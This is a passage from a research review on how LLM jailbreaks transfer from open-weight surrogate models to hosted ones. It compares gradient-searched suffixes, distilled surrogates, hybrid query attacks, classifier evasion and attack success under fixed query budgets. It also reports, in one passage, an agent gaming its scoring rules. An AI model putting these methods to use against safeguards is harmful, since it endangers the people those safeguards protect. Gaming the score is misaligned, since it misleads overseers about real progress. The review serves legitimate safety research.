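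Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4. The 2023 result on GPT-4 may still have been correct, because Zou and colleagues told the providers about the attack before publishing it, and OpenAI could have changed its models or filters in the meantime.

### Similar internal representations

A prompt that exploits one model might also exploit another that processes text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this idea on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*.

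They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. Each model turns a prompt into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and the researchers found the 100 other prompts whose representations were closest. The similarity of two models is

similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either

If the models share 60 of their 100 neighbours for a typical prompt, the similarity is 60 / 140, or about 0.43. Because the prompts are harmless, this measure doesn't depend directly on how the models refuse.

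The researchers then applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each of the 10,329 prompts from every model. They defined a prompt's strength as its average score from the judge on the source model, and asked how well it predicted whether the prompt would work on another model.

The prediction was never poor for highly similar models. It was sometimes good for dissimilar ones too, so high similarity seems sufficient but not necessary for transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

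A correlation like this could have other causes, so Angell and colleagues also tried to make models more similar. They used distillation, training a "student" model on another model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added examples of the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training. The largest change was between Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 2 27B, whose similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. On average, the two models then shared about 59 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, up from about 44.

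Transfer improved for all three pairs of models the researchers tried. For the existing jailbreaks, the distilled students had only become better at identifying which prompts would work, since the target and the prompts stayed the same. But they also computed new GCG suffixes on the students, and these transferred better than suffixes computed on the same models before distillation.

This suggests that an attacker could build a better surrogate for a hosted model by training a student model on its answers to harmless requests. The attacker would need tens of thousands of answers, but each request would look innocent. Angell and colleagues tested only open-weight targets, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a much larger hosted model with separate safeguard classifiers. The training data would also contain no information about those classifiers unless they affected the harmless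 answers.

### Related training data

Zou and colleagues suggested distillation as an explanation for their results. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may be why suffixes optimized on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5. If so, suffixes optimized on a surrogate trained on Claude's answers should work better on Claude.

Their paper partly tests this explanation. Suffixes computed on Llama models trained on Claude's answers had the highest average success across a group of black-box models. But the explanation predicts that Claude in particular would become easier to attack, and an average doesn't show that. Angell and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by measuring transfer to the same model that had supplied the training answers.

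Many companies adapt an open-weight model for their own product and offer it only as a hosted service. *One Leak Away* (2025) tested whether an attacker with access to the original model could predict which jailbreaks would work on models derived from it. It trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of Llama 2 7B, and they were right about 75% of the time on a derived model not seen in training.

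That finding concerns closely related models, and it doesn't imply that shared ancestry always helps attacks transfer. Suffixes did not transfer reliably between the two sizes of Llama 2, which are also closely related.

The choice of surrogates can still matter a great deal. *SALSA* (2026) trains a suffix generator on examples that worked on Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The researchers also tested an older generator on GPT-4o and found that its success depended strongly on which open-weight models its training examples came from. They concluded that suffixes exploit a structure that many models share. However, a method this sensitive to the source of its examples must also depend on features that the models don't share.

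### Similar safety training

Two models could also share a weakness because they learned to refuse in similar ways. Earlier research on several open-weight models found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Moving the activations along this "refusal direction" makes the model more likely to refuse, and removing the direction from them makes the model comply.

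If this account is right, the suffixes that push activations furthest from refusal should transfer best. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that transfer does increase with the size of this push. The evidence includes interventions as well as statistics, so it is stronger than a correlation alone.

Meade and colleagues had already found that two models can refuse the same requests and still differ greatly in how easy they are to jailbreak. They trained the version of Llama 2 without safety training to imitate answers from the safety-trained version. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests across five test sets, but GCG began to succeed on it within the first few steps, while the safety-trained version was slow and difficult to attack.

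A surrogate chosen for its visible behaviour may be easier to break than the target, in which case the search may stop at a suffix that is too weak for the target. The distillation results are compatible with this, since a student can acquire some of its teacher's weaknesses without the teacher's resistance.

The three explanations overlap because models trained on related data tend to develop similar representations and may receive similar safety training. None of the experiments separates them on a hosted model, where outside researchers can't see the activations or the training data.

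### Computed suffixes against newer hosted models

The clearest evidence on newer hosted models concerns prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) computed GCG suffixes on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and tried them unchanged on other models. It considered only cases in which the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B, so the failures on other models are failures of transfer.

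| Target | Suffix for one task | Universal suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (open-weight) | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version (open-weight) | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The suffixes kept working on a model nearly 60 times larger from the same family, but they rarely worked on models from other developers. This fits all three explanations. The rates for harmful requests could differ, because an agent that follows a hidden instruction may not be overcoming a refusal.

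Tests with harmful requests show a similar decline from older to newer models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) improves on GCG's search, and a single suffix it computed on Vicuna 7B succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Success rates on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash were higher than GCG's but still low. The test set included the 25 requests used to compute the suffix, which may have raised the rates slightly.

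*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) has a better result on GPT-5. Its strongest version, SRA+, succeeded on 18.67% of requests, while the attacks by other researchers all scored zero. On GPT-4.1, SRA+ reached 46.67%, slightly ahead of the best competing attack at 43.33%. The researchers credit this to preserving the prompt's meaning during the search, whereas GCG's suffixes are often close to gibberish.

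*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) tested prompts that had worked on open-weight models against GPT-4.1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was again the easiest hosted target. Prompts found on Llama 3.1 8B transferred best on average. The researchers suggest that attacking easier-to-break source models produces weaker prompts, which is consistent with the results on imitation models.

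These hosted models were all at least a generation old by late 2026. SALSA appeared in November 2026, but its hosted targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. High attack success rates on such models are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.

The description of CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* could give a different impression, because it mentions jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". It doesn't name a study or a model. The guest was Matt Fredrikson, who helped develop GCG, so the most likely source is the 2023 GCG paper. If so, the frontier systems were GPT-4, PaLM-2 and the early Claude models.

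### Attack algorithms designed by AI agents

Stronger search algorithms might make up for some of the lost transfer, and AI agents can now design them. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents more than 30 published attack methods and a program for scoring new ones. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly proposed an algorithm, wrote the code, tested it and used the results to plan the next version. It worked on the program that computes suffixes and didn't write any attack prompts itself.

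One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms using a single harmful request. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, its best algorithm got 80% classified as safe, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method.

In another experiment, the agent developed its algorithms on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The task, unrelated to safety, was to make each model output random strings of tokens. The researchers then applied the resulting algorithms to Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best algorithm succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best existing method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%.

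The paper describes this as transfer to a model that the agent had never attacked, but only the algorithm transferred. The researchers ran the algorithm on that model, Meta-SecAlign, and used its gradients to compute new suffixes. Every target in the paper, including those held out from development, is open-weight, and the researchers state that the methods need gradient access to the target.

Claudini provides no direct evidence about hosted models. An attacker could use its algorithms to compute suffixes on a surrogate more efficiently, but Zou and colleagues found that continuing the search for longer on the surrogates could reduce transfer. Agents might avoid this problem by scoring their algorithms on transfer to models outside the search, but the agents in Claudini optimised only the loss on the model they were attacking.

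The agents made most of their progress by combining published techniques and adjusting their settings. Late in one run, Claude began to game the score, for example by trying many random seeds and using longer suffixes than the rules allowed. This lowered the loss on the practice request but didn't help on new ones.

### Prompts in ordinary language

Prompts created without a gradient search can also transfer. Attacks in ordinary language, such as role-play scenarios and misleading context, rely on meanings that any capable model can follow, while a string of odd tokens may depend on how one model processes it.

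In the GCG experiments, one researcher took the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5 and spent up to 30 seconds rewording the readable part of each prompt. Nearly all of the requests then succeeded.

*Guiding not Forcing* (2025) attributes poor transfer to the way gradient search usually imposes constraints that a jailbreak doesn't need, such as one particular opening to the answer. Many prompts can jailbreak a given model, but only some of them also work on other models. According to the paper, the unnecessary constraints steer the search away from these shared prompts, which include some hand-written jailbreaks.

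*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tests transfer with whole conversations. An evolutionary search generated conversations, each with invented earlier exchanges and a final request, and refined them against GPT-oss 120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. The researchers then replayed the 40 conversations that received the highest harm score, unchanged, on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They report high success rates. GCG suffixes, by contrast, failed almost completely on GPT-5.

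The comparison somewhat favors the conversations over the suffixes, because the 40 conversations were the best from a long search and OpenAI developed both the surrogate and two of the three hosted targets. The researchers treat GPT-oss as a different model family, but its safety training may have much in common with GPT-5's. Gemini 3 Flash is the better test of transfer between developers.

Some attackers may not need a surrogate, because they can reuse published jailbreaks. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes how FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, combined mostly public jailbreaks into about 1,500 attacks. Hundreds of these worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the whole set.

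## What is gained by combining an open surrogate with queries to the target?

A transfer attack gets no feedback from the target until the search is over. A query-only attack can use every reply to guide its search, but it uses a target call on every bad candidate. A hybrid attack first tests many candidates on a surrogate model, where each test costs little and the provider can't see it. It then sends only the most promising ones to the target and uses the target's answers to choose the next batch.

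Jailbreak-Zero shortlists prompts on surrogates but doesn't use the target's answers to find better ones.

### What a good ranking is worth

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidate prompts, of which 20 would work on the target. Sending them in random order succeeds on 2% of calls. Now suppose that the attacker ranks them on a surrogate, and the top 100 include 10 of the 20 that work. Sending only those 100 succeeds on 10% of calls, a fivefold improvement. In general,

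gain = share of the working prompts in the shortlist / share of all prompts in the shortlist

Here the gain is 50% / 10% = 5. If the surrogate's ranking is unrelated to what works on the target, the shortlist will contain about two working prompts, and the success rate will stay at 2%. A ranking that reflects quirks specific to the surrogate could even lower the rate. Even with a gain of 5, the shortlist leaves out half of the working prompts, which matters when a request has only one or two.

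*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a surrogate that writes the prompts itself. If a better surrogate raises each prompt's chance of working on the target from 2% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent calls rises from 33% to 88%.

### The origin in image classification

Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) developed the approach for image classifiers in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. Their attack looks for adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough that the classifier mislabels them. It first computes an altered image on several local models and tries it on the target. If that fails, a query-based search starts from the altered image instead of the original. The target returned a full set of prediction scores for each query, which reveals much more than a chatbot's refusal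 does.

The table shows the average number of queries per adversarial example, including queries used in failed attempts, for one of the two search methods tested.

| Target | Direct transfer | Queries, search alone | Queries, hybrid | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 62.8% | 1,610 | 282 | 82% |
| CIFAR10 (small photos) | 63.6% | 1,203 | 276 | 77% |
| ImageNet (larger photos) | 3.4% | 44,354 | 30,089 | 32% |
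| CIFAR10, hardened model | 10.1% | 2,632 | 2,532 | 4% |

On ImageNet, transfer alone almost always failed, but the failed images were still better starting points than the originals.

The saving in queries was only 4% on the hardened model, whose developers had trained it to resist adversarial examples. It rose to 21% when Suya and colleagues switched to surrogates with the same kind of training, but those surrogates cut the saving on the ordinary CIFAR10 model from 77% to 36%. An ensemble of both kinds of surrogate transferred well only to the ordinary model.

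The study also includes a real fivefold gain from ranking. The researchers had 1,000 images, each with an altered version to try on the hardened model, and sorted them by how easily the local models had been fooled. Finding ten that worked took an average of 20.4 queries in this order, compared with 100.8 in random order. The advantage was smaller for the first 50, which took 218 queries instead of 497. Because this ranking picked out the easiest images, the equivalent for a jailbreak would be choosing which harmful request to try first, rather than which prompt to use for a given request.

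Retraining the local models on the target's answers reduced the number of queries on MNIST from 282 to 194 but raised it on CIFAR10 from 276 to 459, perhaps because the images from the search were too similar to one another. The researchers also hoped to use the local models' gradients to choose which way to change an image, but these were almost unrelated to the target's.

### PAL: a surrogate that learns during the attack

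Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, brought the hybrid approach to language models. PAL adapts GCG, the gradient-based suffix search, to targets whose gradients the attacker can't see. It starts from a suffix computed on the surrogate, Vicuna-7B, and repeats these steps:

1. The surrogate's gradients suggest 128 changes to the suffix.
2. The program measures the loss of each changed suffix on the surrogate and keeps the best 32.
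3. It sends those 32 to the target and uses logprobs to measure how likely each one makes a compliant opening.
4. The suffix that does best on the target becomes the starting point for the next round.
5. Optionally, the program fine-tunes the surrogate on the target's replies, so that the two models behave more alike on this kind of prompt.

The researchers allowed up to 25,000 queries for each of 50 AdvBench requests. Most queries generated only one token. To reduce usage further, the program stopped measuring a suffix once the target's reply differed from the desired opening, provided the reply to another suffix still matched it. People judged the final answers.

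| Target | TAP | PAL, fixed surrogate | PAL, tuned surrogate | Average queries on successes, fixed / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 80% | 78% | 84% | 1,700 / 2,800 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 58% | 70% | 74% | 3,700 / 6,100 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 48% | 42% | 10,700 / 13,400 |

PAL needed far more target calls than TAP, but its calls were so short that a successful attack with the fixed surrogate cost $0.24 to $1.54 on average, compared with $1.34 to $3.85 for TAP. These estimates use January 2024 prices and assume Llama 2 is behind OpenAI's API.

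Sitawarin and colleagues removed the surrogate from PAL in a black-box experiment on Llama 2. This version, RAL, chooses changes at random and sends them all to the target. It succeeded on 26% of requests, compared with 48% for PAL with a fixed surrogate.

The surrogate therefore saved queries, but probably not money. If every failed request used all 25,000 queries, PAL made about 38,000 queries per success, while the published costs imply about 82,000 for RAL. However, PAL also needs a graphics processor to run the surrogate, which brings its cost per success to about $5.40, compared with $4.70 for RAL. An attacker worried about detection would still prefer PAL because it makes fewer queries. The researchers didn't run RAL on GPT-3.5, so they didn't measure the surrogate's contribution on a hosted model.

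Another of their experiments suggests a limit to what a surrogate's gradients can add. With full access to Llama 2, an improved version of GCG made the model begin its response with the exact intended words for 94% of requests. The same search with random changes in place of gradients reached 78%. Even the target's own gradients added only 16 percentage points, and a surrogate's should usually add less.

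The evidence for tuning is also mixed. Without it, the surrogate's loss often rose or levelled off while the target's loss was falling, so the surrogate was becoming a poor guide to the best suffixes. With tuning, the two losses fell together. But the number of requests that succeeded, out of 50, rose by only two or three on the GPT-3.5 models and fell by three on Llama 2, and these differences could be due to chance. Tuning also increased the number of queries on all three targets.

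### Making a model produce an exact string

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) introduces GCQ (Greedy Coordinate Query), which instead tries to make the target output a particular harmful sentence word for word. This is harder than getting any compliant answer, but success doesn't show that the model would give useful help with a harmful request.

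GCQ keeps a list of the best prompts so far, makes thousands of small changes to the leading one, and ranks the results on a surrogate. In the main experiment, it tested 8,192 changes per round on Mistral 7B and sent the best 32 to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, again using logprobs to compare them. Mistral 7B was a base model with no safety training, so it could offer little to a pure transfer attack because it had no refusals to overcome. But it could still be used to estimate which prompts made a sentence more likely.

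GCQ produced 79.6% of 574 harmful strings for at most 10 cents each and 86.0% for at most 20 cents. The whole experiment cost $80. Some of this success came from the starting prompt, which produced 161 of the strings before any search. GCQ produced about 81% of the other 413 for at most 20 cents each. When the researchers started from random text instead, only two of the first 20 strings succeeded.

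Tests on open-weight models show more clearly what queries add to a surrogate. Suffixes computed on the 13B version of Vicuna and sent unchanged to the 7B version never produced the exact string. GCQ succeeded 38.8% of the time with the same surrogate and target. The rate was about twice as high, 79.1%, when Hayase and colleagues used the 7B model as its own surrogate, which gives a perfect ranking.

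The paper also describes a version with no surrogate. It tries one random replacement at each position in the suffix, then makes all further attempts at the position where this helped most. On Vicuna 7B, this version was about 30% more efficient than the original GCG, even though GCG used the model's gradients. Adding gradients to the new search made it about twice as efficient as GCG. The researchers didn't try the surrogate-free version on GPT-3.5, so, as with PAL, the surrogate's value on a hosted model is unknown.

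They did attack a hosted classifier without a surrogate. OpenAI's moderation service returned a score for each category of harmful content, and they searched for a suffix that lowered the total. After 2,000 requests, each scoring a batch of texts, one suffix got 99.2% of 554 new harmful strings past the service, although about a third of all the strings passed without a suffix. A surrogate is less useful when the target returns such detailed scores, but the safeguard classifiers on hosted models don't normally show their scores to users.

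### TriageFuzz: choosing which words to change

PAL and GCQ both need logprobs, which many leading hosted models no longer return. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents TriageFuzz, a hybrid attack that works from the text of the target's replies instead. Its attacker model, Vicuna-13B, writes the prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B serves as the surrogate.

The surrogate doesn't screen prompts before they go to the target. The program instead reads its internal activity to estimate how much each word contributes to a refusal. The attacker model then rewrites the words with the highest scores and adjusts the rest of the prompt to fit. The target answers every new version. If none succeeds, a small classifier trained on the surrogate's internal representations gives each failed prompt a refusal score s, and prompts with lower scores get more new versions in the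 next round. The share for prompt i is

wᵢ = exp(−sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(−sⱼ / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the search favours low scores. Suppose τ is 0.3 and two failed prompts score 0.6 and 0.9. Their shares are 73% and 27%, so out of ten new versions, seven would build on the first prompt and three on the second.

This works only if the surrogate's refusal scores help predict the target's refusals. Chen and colleagues compared models on a mix of harmful and harmless requests and found rank correlations that were often close to 0.90. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because two models that separated equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests perfectly but ranked the requests within each group at random would still have a correlation of 0.75. TriageFuzz has to distinguish between disguised versions of the same harmful request, which is harder.

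On HarmBench requests, TriageFuzz reached a 90% success rate against Gemma-7B, an open-weight model, with a budget of 18 target calls. The best competing method needed 62. Its lead was also large on three hosted models, all now old, with a budget of 25 calls:

| Target | PAIR | TAP | TriageFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.0% | 58.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 52.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.0% | 24.5% | 80.5% |

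It is less clear how much of this lead comes from the surrogate. In one ablation on three open-weight targets, the program picked the words to change at random, and success rose more slowly as the budget grew. Random choice is a weak control, because an attacker model could probably guess which words in a harmful request look dangerous, and the researchers didn't test that. The ablation also kept the surrogate's refusal scores, so no experiment removed the surrogate completely.

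Changing the attacker model, which writes the prompts, affected the success rate more than changing the surrogate. The average success rate across six open-weight targets at 10 calls ranged from 60% to 83% with three different attacker models, but only from 63% to 64% with three different surrogates. The surrogates may all have captured the same general features of refusal, as Chen and colleagues argue, or the surrogate may matter less than the attacker model.

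An attack can also achieve this kind of efficiency without a surrogate. JSB, the query-only method from Tan and colleagues, averaged 89.8% on HarmBench at 10 calls against open-weight models, compared with 63.8% for TriageFuzz. The two studies used different targets and attacker models, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

### Where the gain should shrink

PAL, GCQ and TriageFuzz report no results on a hosted language model newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models differ from those tested in three ways that should make a surrogate less useful, and the experiments only partly test each difference.

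| Condition | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| No logprobs | TriageFuzz on three hosted models | PAL and GCQ without logprobs |
| Target trained differently from the surrogate | Image classifiers, and Vicuna models of different sizes | Different surrogates against the same hosted language model |
| Separate safeguard classifiers | TriageFuzz on open-weight models behind Llama Guard | The same attack with and without its surrogate behind a classifier |

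Without logprobs, PAL and GCQ could still use the surrogate to make a shortlist, but they couldn't tell which of several refused prompts had come closest to succeeding. TriageFuzz uses the surrogate's refusal score to judge this. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) uses no surrogate. It shows the target two candidates, asks which is closer to the goal, and then compares the chosen one with a new candidate.

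When the target's training differs from the surrogate's, the attacker could train a surrogate for that target. *Distillability of LLM Security Logic* (2025) trains a local model to rank variants of an attack by their predicted success rate on the target. Collecting the training data takes many target calls, so this makes most sense for an attacker with many requests.

For attacks on newer models, a general-purpose surrogate can sometimes work nearly as well as probing the target directly. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) built adversarial examples for models that accept both images and text. Using the open-weight Qwen3-VL as the surrogate gave success rates of 93% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Probing each target directly raised these rates by only four to six points. These were not text jailbreaks, however, and a surrogate that processes images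 much as the target does may still refuse different requests.

A target's safety classifier is a separate problem because the surrogate usually doesn't have one. When Chen and colleagues put Llama Guard in front of the six open-weight targets, TriageFuzz's average success rate at 25 calls fell from 92% to 58%.

The surrogate can remain just as useful when the success rate falls. In the example with 1,000 prompts, if a classifier blocks half of the working prompts both inside and outside the shortlist, the success rate falls to 5% with the surrogate and 1% without it, so the gain is still fivefold. But if the classifier blocks eight of the ten working prompts in the shortlist and none of the ten outside it, the rates are 2% and 1.2%, and the gain falls to about 1.7 times.

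## Which method does best when all have the same query budget?

No attack does best at every budget and on every target. In a comparison by He and colleagues, TAP is ahead of Best-of-N on one model after five target calls but behind it after 100. With 20 calls, a method that combines several simpler attacks comes first on three newer hosted models, though on one of those models it beats TAP by only three requests in 100. The comparison includes no transfer attacks, so it doesn't show whether a query-only attack beats a transfer attack with the same number of target calls.

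### Why published success rates don't line up

Published success rates for the same attack on the same target can differ greatly. On GPT-5.1 with AdvBench requests, TAP's rate is 79.4% in *Break Me If You Can* and 0% in *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). On Llama 3.1 8B with HarmBench requests, TAP's rate is 8.7% in *Break Me If You Can* and 91.5% in the study by He and colleagues.

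A stricter judge in one study can't easily explain this pattern, because *Break Me If You Can* reports the much higher figure for GPT-5.1 but the much lower one for Llama, and it roughly agrees with He and colleagues on GPT-4o (75.2% and 85.0%). Fang and colleagues' version of TAP also seems to work properly, since it succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 94% in the original paper.

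Most published results hold up when the set-up stays the same. Fang and colleagues had AI agents turn 30 published attacks into working programs, then ran each one on the original paper's target and requests, with the original judge where possible. The new success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, which suggests that much of the disagreement between papers comes from their different set-ups.

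Even small details of the set-up can affect the measured success rate. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work. When the judge only checked for refusal phrases, changing the length of the target's responses could change the success rate by up to 30%.

Using the same requests and judge for every attack removes some of these differences, but not the difference in budgets. Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten targets with AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge, but each attack kept the search settings from its own paper. In their conference presentation, they leave the choice of attacks under a fixed budget to future work.

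### Eleven attacks with up to 100 calls

The Fair-ASR protocol (He et al., August 2026) gives every attack the same maximum number of target calls per request and stops the test at the first response that the judge accepts.

The main experiment included 11 attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, with Llama Guard 4 as the judge. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two GPT-oss models and one hosted model, GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the prompts for every attack that needs an attacker model. The table shows success rates within 100 calls, except that attacks with fixed templates stop when they run out.

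| Attack | General approach | Average of five targets | GPT-4o | GPT-oss 120B | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | An attacker model rewords the request and embeds it in another task | 98.7% | 98.5% | 97.0% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | Eight fixed programming templates | 90.7% | 89.0% | 83.5% | – |
| CipherChat | Five fixed encodings | 88.5% | 96.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Best-of-N | Random changes | 81.3% | 54.5% | 71.0% | 42.5 |
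| TAP | Tree search | 70.3% | 85.0% | 22.5% | 40.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | Evolutionary search for varied prompts | 65.9% | 63.0% | 0.0% | 48.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | An attacker model with a library of strategies | 61.7% | 72.5% | 16.0% | 51.2 |
| PAIR | Refinement from replies | 60.8% | 78.5% | 30.5% | 47.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | Mutation of existing jailbreaks | 43.7% | 15.0% | 15.5% | 62.4 |
| AutoDAN | Genetic search | 27.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 80.4 |
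| DeepInception | Eight fixed fictional templates | 24.1% | 34.0% | 0.0% | – |

Complicated searches often did worse than simple methods. With at most eight calls per request, CodeAttack beat TAP's average at 100 calls. However, people had already put effort into finding templates that succeed, and He et al. acknowledge that counting calls to the target leaves out this effort.

CipherChat's score may be too high. *ContextualJailbreak* also tested an attack that encodes the request, and that attack succeeded less than 2.5% of the time on each of four open-weight models. CipherChat scored between 76.5% and 93.5% on three of the same models. The two attacks may differ in important ways, but *ContextualJailbreak* also used a stricter standard, counting only answers that its judge rated nearly complete or better. Llama Guard 4 may have accepted many answers that would be of little use to an attacker.

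### How the ranking changes with the budget

On Llama 3.1 8B, whether TAP or Best-of-N did better depended on the query budget. Within five calls, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of HarmBench requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

He and colleagues also give average success rates at several budgets for the same five targets, using 100 JailbreakBench requests.

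| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 65.4% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 47.8% | 54.4% |

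TAP's advantage comes early. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the first step of the search produced 247 of TAP's 477 successes on Claude Fable 5. Best-of-N starts more slowly but keeps finding new successes. *Break Me If You Can* doesn't report when TAP succeeds.

The average combines very different results across targets. With 100 calls on the JailbreakBench requests, Best-of-N led TAP by 74% to 31% on GPT-oss 120B and by 79% to 56% on GPT-oss 20B. On GPT-4o, the only hosted model in this experiment, TAP led by 87% to 57%, so more calls don't always let Best-of-N catch up.

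Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Best-of-N's lead on Llama 3.1 8B at 100 calls comes from nine requests out of 200. When He and colleagues repeatedly resampled the requests, the shapes of the curves were stable, but the uncertainty ranges of some attacks overlapped. Those ranges also exclude variation from rerunning the attacks or using another judge.

An equal budget also doesn't guarantee that each attack uses its queries effectively. He and colleagues let PAIR refine its prompts for up to 100 rounds, although later rounds had helped little in its developers' tests. This choice may partly explain PAIR's slow rise after ten calls. Best-of-N was at a disadvantage because all targets ran at temperature zero, which had lowered its success rate in the original experiments.

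### Saving target calls by using the attacker model

ReNeLLM makes few calls to the target, but it can call the attacker model several times before contacting it. After the attacker model rewrites a request, a separate filter checks whether the new version is still harmful, and a failed check triggers another rewrite.

The next table shows this trade-off on Llama 3.1 8B with JailbreakBench requests. The target figures are the smallest budgets at which each attack reached the stated success rate, and the attacker figures are averages per request.

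| Attack | Target budget for 60% | Attacker calls | Target budget for 90% | Attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | Not reached | – |

ReNeLLM suits an attacker who wants to avoid the provider's attention. PAIR and Rainbow Teaming suit one who has little computing power and isn't worried about detection. At the 90% level, TAP is a poor choice for either attacker because it needs more calls of each kind than Rainbow Teaming.

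The choice of attacker model also changes these comparisons. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen with the similarly sized Mistral 7B on JailbreakBench, PAIR's average success at 100 calls rose from 54.4% to 62.6%, while Rainbow Teaming's fell from 77.2% to 66.4%. Both attacker models are small, and given Panfilov and colleagues' results, a stronger one would probably help TAP and PAIR. It would not help Best-of-N.

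### Newer hosted models with 20 calls

He and colleagues then tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 JailbreakBench requests, with a limit of 20 calls to the target model. They added their own attack, ReCode, which combines rewriting by an attacker model with random changes and a fixed template. The developers of all three tested models have since released stronger ones.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
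|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% |

The ranking of the older attacks depends on the target. ReNeLLM did best of them on Gemini and TAP did best on GPT-5 and Claude, but their averages are almost identical, at 35.3% and 35.0%. Best-of-N did badly on every target. Its average rose from zero at one call to 4.3% at ten and 7.0% at 20, while TAP's rose from 3.7% to 20.3% and 35.0%. In the earlier experiment, Best-of-N and TAP were level at 30 calls, but nothing in these curves suggests that they would be here.

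Fang and colleagues reached an apparently opposite result on GPT-5.1, where attacks that sample many prompts had an average success rate of 50.9%, compared with 26.8% for attacks that learn from the target's replies. On GPT-4, learning from replies did better, with 71.5% compared with 45.0% for sampling. Most of their sampling attacks disguise the request much more heavily than Best-of-N does, so the result isn't evidence that small random changes would work well on GPT-5.1. The budgets also differed.

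In their second experiment, He and colleagues also changed the judge from Llama Guard 4 to GPT-4o, and counted only the top score of 5 as a success. CodeAttack provides a rough check on the effect of this change, because its eight templates fit within both query budgets. On the same JailbreakBench requests, its success rate fell from 89% to 86% on GPT-oss 20B and from 82% to 76% on GPT-oss 120B. The new judge therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the drop to between 11% and 33% on the newer hosted models.

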